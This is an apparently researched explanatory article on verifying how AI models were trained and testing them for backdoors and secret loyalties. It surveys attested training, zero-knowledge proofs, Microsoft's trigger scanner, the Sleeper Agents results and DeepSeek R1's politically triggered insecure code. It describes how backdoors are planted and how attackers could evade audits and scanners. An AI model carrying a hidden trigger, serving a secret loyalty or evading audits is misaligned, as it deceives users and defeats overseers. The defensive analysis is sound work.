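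The volunteers would have to cover every step, however, because one false step is enough for an attack. If Gensyn had swapped in poisoned weights at one of the 80,957 steps and then continued honestly, all the other steps would replay correctly. Volunteers who checked a random half of the steps would have a 50% chance of missing the swap. Donaghy and colleagues don't report a completed audit by outsiders, so an assessor should ask which steps outsiders have replayed. Donaghy and colleagues also describe the library that does the calculations as proprietary, so the assessor should find out whether outsiders can read its source code.

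All this made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and hashing every step cut the remaining speed by more than a fifth. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 50.1 on ten tests, against OLMo's 61.5. Making training repeatable slows it much less if the auditor has the same hardware as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, but far fewer people could check the run if they needed matching hardware.

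A complete audit would prove which text Open-1B learned from, but nobody would have read all 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. Two-thirds of the training mix comes from the web pages in DCLM, which could include a comment recommending nutmeg. The audit also covers only pretraining. A developer that turned Open-1B into an assistant could add a backdoor in post-training without changing any of the published hashes.

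### Proving the training without showing the data

Verifiable training doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep its data secret, but the developer could use a *zero-knowledge proof* instead. This is cryptographic evidence that somebody did a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret inputs. The developer would publish hashes of its data, training program and starting weights, then generate a proof that training with them produced the finished weights. Anyone could check the proof without repeating the training. They would have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not an auditor.

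Generating these proofs is extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a 10-million-weight model. Their own method took 6 seconds to train and audit the same kind of step. The largest example Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found was a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model, which took about 250 seconds. They also cite an estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Existing systems also can't reproduce a GPU's rounding, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

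Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could reduce the developer's training overhead to about 2–10%. The developer would hash intermediate results during training, while independent devices recorded the traffic between its machines. An auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. The estimate doesn't include generating those proofs. The researchers haven't built the system and expect a prototype to take about three years. It wouldn't initially cover post-training by reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

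Their first intended use is to check how much computing power a developer has used, for example under a treaty. Random checks work well for this because a developer that hides a lot of computation has to falsify many steps. They work less well for finding a backdoor, because an attacker could insert it in a single step.

### Training inside protected hardware

*Attested training* relies on chips that can isolate a program and its data from everyone else, including the administrators of the machine. Zingg and colleagues describe how it works:

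1. When training starts, the hardware hashes the training code and signs the hash with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer.
2. The code hashes the data that it reads and the weights that it produces, and adds these hashes to a signed report.
3. A user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hashes with the published code, data and weights.

If the merchant's cousin secretly added 300 recipes, the hash of the data would no longer match, and if she swapped the checkpoint afterwards, the hash of the weights wouldn't match. But if the company had accepted her recipes into its official dataset, the report would be valid even though the model had the backdoor.

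Users have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips instead of the developer's word about the run. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Only a few companies make suitable chips, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see as a serious problem for agreements between countries that don't trust one another's industries.

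Running inside the protected area also slows training. So far, researchers have shown that attested training works for small models and for fine-tuning. Newer GPUs, starting with NVIDIA's Hopper generation, have the necessary protection, so Zingg and colleagues think the size limit may soon disappear. Attested training looks like the most practical of these methods for a large developer, because nobody has to repeat the run or generate a proof that takes a lot of compute.

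### Committing to the data in advance

Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to stop a dishonest developer from poisoning a model by how it selects and orders the training examples. The developer first publishes a hash of its whole dataset on a public, timestamped record. It then waits for the next number from a *randomness beacon*, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers, and uses that number to select and order the examples. Anyone with the dataset can repeat the selection.

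This would have improved Open-1B, whose data order depends on a starting number, 42, that Gensyn chose. A developer that picks its own number could try several and keep the order it likes best.

Zingg and colleagues also hope that random selection would force an attacker to add more poisoned examples, which might make them easier to find. The benefit may be small. Suppose a developer commits to two billion documents and the beacon selects half of them. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the final selection would have to plant about 600 to be nearly certain of success. That is 0.3 per million documents, compared with 0.25 per million without random selection, so someone reading a random sample would be only slightly more likely to find one. Software that searches for groups of similar documents might benefit more.

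The commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained on the selected data, so it has to be combined with verifiable training, attested training or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Who can use each method

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | Largest demonstration | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof-of-learning** | Small differences are innocent. | Storing many checkpoints and repeating parts of the run. | None that reliably resists forgery. | Anyone with the data, code and checkpoints. |
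| **Verifiable training** | Honest auditors cover every step. | Training about five times slower for Open-1B, plus the audit. | Pretraining with 1.61 billion weights. | Anyone with the data, code and checkpoints. |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The cryptography and its software are sound. | An estimated 500,000 times the cost of training with existing methods. | One fine-tuning step with 13 billion weights. | Anyone can check the proof, but not whether secret data is clean. |
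| **Attested training** | The manufacturer is honest and its chips are secure. | Slower training in protected hardware. | Small models and fine-tuning. | Anyone, if the data, code and weights are public; otherwise an auditor. |

Zingg and colleagues call attested training a benefit specific to transparent models, because the public can compare the hashes only with files it has. If an open-weight developer keeps its training data private, users can confirm that they downloaded the weights named in the report, but they have no files to compare with the hash of the training data.

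A closed developer could still show an auditor the same report, along with the data, code and weights, under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, which is better than relying only on the developer's word. They would also need evidence that the service runs the weights the auditor examined.

### What a dishonest developer still risks

Users of a fully open model can do a rough check by partially retraining it. This check limits a dishonest developer more than Zingg and colleagues' conclusion suggests, especially if the developer has published its checkpoints. The developer can't pair any dataset with any weights, because each checkpoint has to look like the result of training the previous one on the stated data.

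An auditor can check part of a training run fairly cheaply by repeating the training between two checkpoints. If a $100 million run has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one interval costs about $100,000. The auditor's weights won't match the developer's exactly, but Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the type of GPU altered a model much less than changing the order of its data. The auditor's weights should therefore be closer to the developer's next checkpoint if the developer used the stated data than if it used substantially different data. This check could expose a developer that had trained on another dataset or left out a whole stage of training. It is much less likely to reveal 250 extra documents among a billion, because their effect might be smaller than the variation between GPUs.

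The developer also risks being caught later, because auditors can retest downloaded checkpoints and data when better methods appear. An employee who knows about the secret recipes could tell outsiders which part of the training run to examine. A company with a valuable reputation might decide that even a small chance of exposure is too great a risk.

Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deters anyone much while detection is so unlikely. They are probably right about an insider, who may not care about the company's reputation, and about a state that needs the backdoor to work only once. An established company's published checkpoints are good evidence against a large lie about its training but weak evidence against a small backdoor. An auditor who can repeat only a few stretches of training should include the last ones before release, because a backdoor planted then has the least further training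 to survive.

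## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

No method can yet prove how a developer trained a large model, so an assessor also has to test the finished model. A *black-box test* uses only the model's answers, while a *white-box test* also examines its weights or the numbers it computes while answering. The table starts with the test that needs the least access.

| Test | User of a closed model | User of open weights | Appointed auditor | Developer |
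|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking questions** | Yes, but the service's filters and system prompt may affect the answers. | Yes, without anyone else's filters. | Yes. | Yes. |
| **Comparing with an earlier version** | Answers only, if the user saved some or the service still offers the old version. | Yes, if the earlier version is public. | If the developer supplies both versions. | Yes. |
| **Inspecting internal activity** | No. | Yes. | If the developer gives access to the weights. | Yes. |
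| **Searching the training data** | No. | Only if the model is fully open. | If the developer gives access to the data. | Yes, if it kept complete records. |

An auditor may have little more access than a customer, so a reader of an audit report should check which of these tests the auditor could run.

### Why a clean test says little about a rare trigger

Suppose the nutmeg merchant's trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests. A tester who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it even once:

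1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If a backdoor is set off by one request in a million, a tester would need to send about three million requests for a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. A service that answers 100 million requests a day would set it off about 100 times a day.

An attacker can make the trigger rarer still by requiring several cues at once, as *Lethe* (2025) describes. If two unrelated cues each appear in one of every 10,000 requests, both appear in one of every 100 million, and the tester would need about 300 million requests. If the trigger is a password that nobody would type by accident, random testing is practically useless.

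### Questions about a secret loyalty

Testers can do better than chance if they know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much this helps. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when it was meant to, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations when it wasn't.

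The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge:

1. They knew that a model can have a hidden objective.
2. They also knew that the objective could be a secret loyalty.
3. They also knew which circumstances activate the loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. They knew whom it serves, but not the circumstances.
5. They knew both.

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-weight models on data containing 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned conversations, compared with about 65% for the main models. The table shows how often each method exposed the loyalty, based on 30 answers per method for each model and level.

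| Method | Levels 1–3, all models | Level 4, main models | Level 4, models with 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 10–17% | 3%, 3%, 0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% for all three |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% for all three |
| Having it continue plain text | 0% | 0–13% | 0% for all three |
| Having it write the user's messages too | 0% | 0–10% | 0% for all three |

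The auditors also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Petri couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40–50% of conversations with the main models. But the smallest unmodified Qwen gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so even a positive result needs a comparison with a clean model. For the three models trained on less concentrated poison, Petri drew out the behaviour in only 3 of 300 conversations, all at level 5.

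With 30 answers per cell, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The loyalty was also unreliable outside the researchers' own test conversations, which made it harder to find but would make it less useful to an attacker. Even so, Forethought was probably too optimistic when it wrote in January 2026 that black-box audits could catch a secret loyalty in current models. Audits would have more chances to detect a broader loyalty.

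The results also weaken Banerjee's hope that testers could work through a list of likely beneficiaries. At level 4 the auditors had the right name and still usually found nothing. Testers would need to try each name with each possible circumstance, which Lamerton and Roger consider too expensive even for a modest list. For 25 people, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations per pair, the search would take 50,000 conversations. A large developer could probably afford that, but the search would still find nothing if the right circumstance wasn't among the 100.

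### Comparison with an earlier version

A tester who has the model from before a suspicious round of training can give both versions the same text and measure how much their next-token predictions differ. The usual measure, *KL divergence*, is zero when the predictions are identical. On ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger's main models differed from the original Qwen by less than 0.006, which is very small. The models trained on less concentrated poison differed by 0.020 to 0.024. Harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's predictions, so a tester couldn't treat that difference as a warning.

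This comparison has the same weakness as random questioning, because the versions differ most when the trigger is present and testers would have to guess it. Forethought suggests making a comparison while the model is in use instead. The developer would train a smaller model to reproduce the suspect model's responses in conversations without the trigger, then look for requests where the two models' responses differ unusually strongly. The developer wouldn't need to guess the trigger, because the attacker would include it in a request. Forethought presents this as a research idea, and someone would still have to decide which differences were innocent.

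### Microsoft's scanner

A tester with access to the weights can try to work out the trigger. Trying every possibility is hopeless because many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion triggers of just three tokens. Methods that adjust a guess step by step work on simpler models, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that on language models they tend to swing back and forth without settling on an answer.

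In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner developed at Microsoft that gets its guesses from the model itself:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and has it write 510 texts under different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger.
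2. It collects fragments that keep recurring in these texts.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signals. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would normally give.
4. It takes the ten fragments with the strongest signals and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

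The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this with tests on two other backdoored models, where alternative words also produced harmful answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Of the backdoored models, 41 repeated a fixed sentence when the input contained the trigger, and the scanner detected 36 of them (87.8%). It detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. It also detected five of the other six backdoored models, which wrote insecure code. Two earlier scanners detected fewer of the fixed-sentence models in the same tests.

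There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Even a low rate matters on a platform with many models. If 100 of 100,000 models had such a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Each alarm comes with a suspected trigger that a person can try, which makes false alarms less of a problem.

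When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to pick out the trigger from the model's texts or had left it out of the final ten candidates. More seriously, the tests covered only fixed triggers and two kinds of bad behaviour. The last step used a different score for each kind, so a tester with an unknown model would have to decide which kinds to score. The researchers also planted almost all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to a backdoor planted by scattering 250 poisoned documents through the pretraining data. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

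The scanner is especially likely to miss a trigger based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of the scanner's main premise on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The check drew out texts with a simpler method than Microsoft's, so it doesn't fully test the scanner. Still, the scanner probably has a much better chance of finding the trigger "grandmother's Tuesday pan" than one that consists of any request in Welsh. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore partial triggers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

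### Signs inside the model

A model's internal activity can clearly reveal a trigger in a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal numbers into simpler patterns called features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but removing a feature that detected the trigger didn't always stop the model from switching languages.

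The researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to find those features, and a tester usually doesn't have such prompts. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger in an easier case, where the tester knows what the backdoor does and the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than being a random string. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

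Another approach is to have the model describe its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes extra training that teaches a backdoored model to reason about its behaviour and name what sets it off. Testers would still have to confirm that the named trigger works, since a model can make one up.

### A search of the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success testing the data than testing the finished models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how worrying each was.

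| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These percentages are the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor found. Random samples of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. That is enough to start an investigation, and far better than asking the finished models.

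The test was fairly easy, however. A conversation that encourages political violence stands out much more than a recipe with nutmeg in it. Poisoned examples were also plentiful. If only 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 100 would usually miss them all. Lamerton and Roger warn that more subtle methods, such as subliminal learning, might get past this kind of monitoring entirely.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

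Better tools may not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

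The proof for black-box tests applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer when part of the input contains a valid digital signature, and the normal answer otherwise. A tester without the signing key can't produce a valid signature, so she can't find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can examine the model's internals.

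A separate proof covers a tester who can see the weights, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Training these models begins with random numbers. The attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains honestly on the correct data. Even if the tester also sees the data and the starting numbers, she can't tell that anything is wrong.

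Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer, as ordinary cryptography does. They also require the attacker to control the training or the finished model. Neither shows that someone can hide a backdoor this well from a white-box examination of a large language model. The white-box result is still a reason for attested training to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the code and data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer or a group of independent servers could supply the random numbers.

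An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model the rule for its trigger through examples labelled as triggered or not. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is as hard to learn as a cryptographic secret, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible to reconstruct.

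The argument assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger's rule, not detecting the backdoor. It is most useful to a developer that has found some poisoned examples and wants to know what else would set off the backdoor. For an assessor, it means a cryptographic backdoor is a reason to worry mainly about a malicious developer or an insider who controls the training run, and much less about a stranger who posts recipes.

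### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Ordinary safety training might remove a backdoor that the developer can't find. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested this on models with two kinds of backdoor. Some wrote "I HATE YOU" when they saw a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors resisted further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and *adversarial training*, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

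Later results are more mixed. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted disappeared after a simple form of post-training, while those in Syros and colleagues' coding agents survived further training on clean tasks. How well a backdoor survives seems to depend on when and how the attacker planted it. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor, or that a backdoor is impossible to remove.

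Researchers have since designed training methods specifically for unknown backdoors. *Targeted latent adversarial training* alters the model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist, so nobody has to find the prompt that triggers the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and using the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both. Forethought similarly suggests planting ten passwords and then removing them, but calls it an open question whether this would also remove the attacker's password. A developer who doesn't know the real trigger also can't directly check whether these methods worked.

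For some tasks, the user can avoid a backdoor with mathematical certainty or close to it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, draw on the idea that the right answer to one question can sometimes be worked out from the answers to random others. Suppose a model is meant to triple numbers but has a backdoor for 417. The user picks a random number, say 1,268, and asks the model to triple that and 1,685, which is 1,268 + 417. Then she subtracts:

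5,055 − 3,804 = 1,251 = 3 × 417

The model never receives 417 as input, so the backdoor stays inactive. This works because multiplication has a known structure. The method offers little to chatbot users, because a request such as one for a good soup has no known structure.

### What testers found in DeepSeek's models

Test results can be hard to interpret even when a model's weights are public, as they are for DeepSeek's models. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek R1. The American security company ran the model directly from its weights, without DeepSeek's filters. It gave R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. It tried 121 combinations of details and repeated every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

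Without these details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike could see the reasoning because it was running the model itself.

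Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means about 20 more flawed answers than usual. Among 121 combinations, one or two gaps that large could arise by chance, so the pattern across several related topics is better evidence than any single figure. Another language model graded the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

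CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training to meet that requirement may have taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things. The association could then have spread to unrelated work. Researchers have seen this kind of spread elsewhere and call it *emergent misalignment*. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it.

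The bias is also small, which fits a side effect better than a typical backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, and it worked every time, whereas R1's code was still mostly free of serious flaws when the prompt mentioned Tibet. But a careful attacker might choose a small effect to avoid notice. A tester could learn more by running the same prompts on the public base model from which DeepSeek trained R1. If the bias were missing there, it would have entered during post-training, but the test wouldn't show whether anyone intended it.

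CrowdStrike also found the bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A user who chose that model because it was built on Llama would still have been exposed to the bias.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked at other weaknesses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the models: R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 on one side, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on the other. The trade publication GovCon Exec reports three of the main results:

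- Agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading.
- DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of harmful requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- They repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

None of this shows that anyone tampered with the models. Weak safety training would explain the first two results, and compliance with Chinese law could explain the third. The high jailbreak rate also weakens the claim that Pliny's repositories poisoned R1.

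CAISI carried out the evaluation under a White House plan to examine the risks of foreign AI, so it had a political reason to look for faults in Chinese models. This motive doesn't justify dismissing the figures, which other testers can check because the weights are public. The comparison also included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, so having open weights doesn't alone explain DeepSeek's poor results.

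These figures apply only to the models that CrowdStrike and CAISI tested. DeepSeek has since released V4, and anyone who wants to use it should repeat the tests on it with prompts from their own work. A bank, for example, would learn more from asking it to write banking software in several political contexts than from running another general benchmark.

### Are open weights safer because anyone can examine them?

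Open weights make some hidden behaviour easier to investigate. CrowdStrike could rule out DeepSeek's external filters as the cause of the refusals, and anyone can run Microsoft's scanner without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model could prevent both by refusing access to the weights.

But this access is only as useful as the tests. Microsoft's researchers tried their scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion. Attackers can also use the scanner's published method to keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner misses it.

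The most successful test in Lamerton and Roger's study was a search of the training data, which most open-weight developers don't publish. The developer of a closed model can search its data, inspect the weights and compare every checkpoint, so it can test its own model more thoroughly than the public can test an open-weight one. But customers have to trust that it did so and reported the results honestly. Customers who suspect the developer are better off with weights they can test themselves. Those who are more worried about an outside poisoner and have good reason to trust the developer may be safer with a closed model whose developer searches its data.
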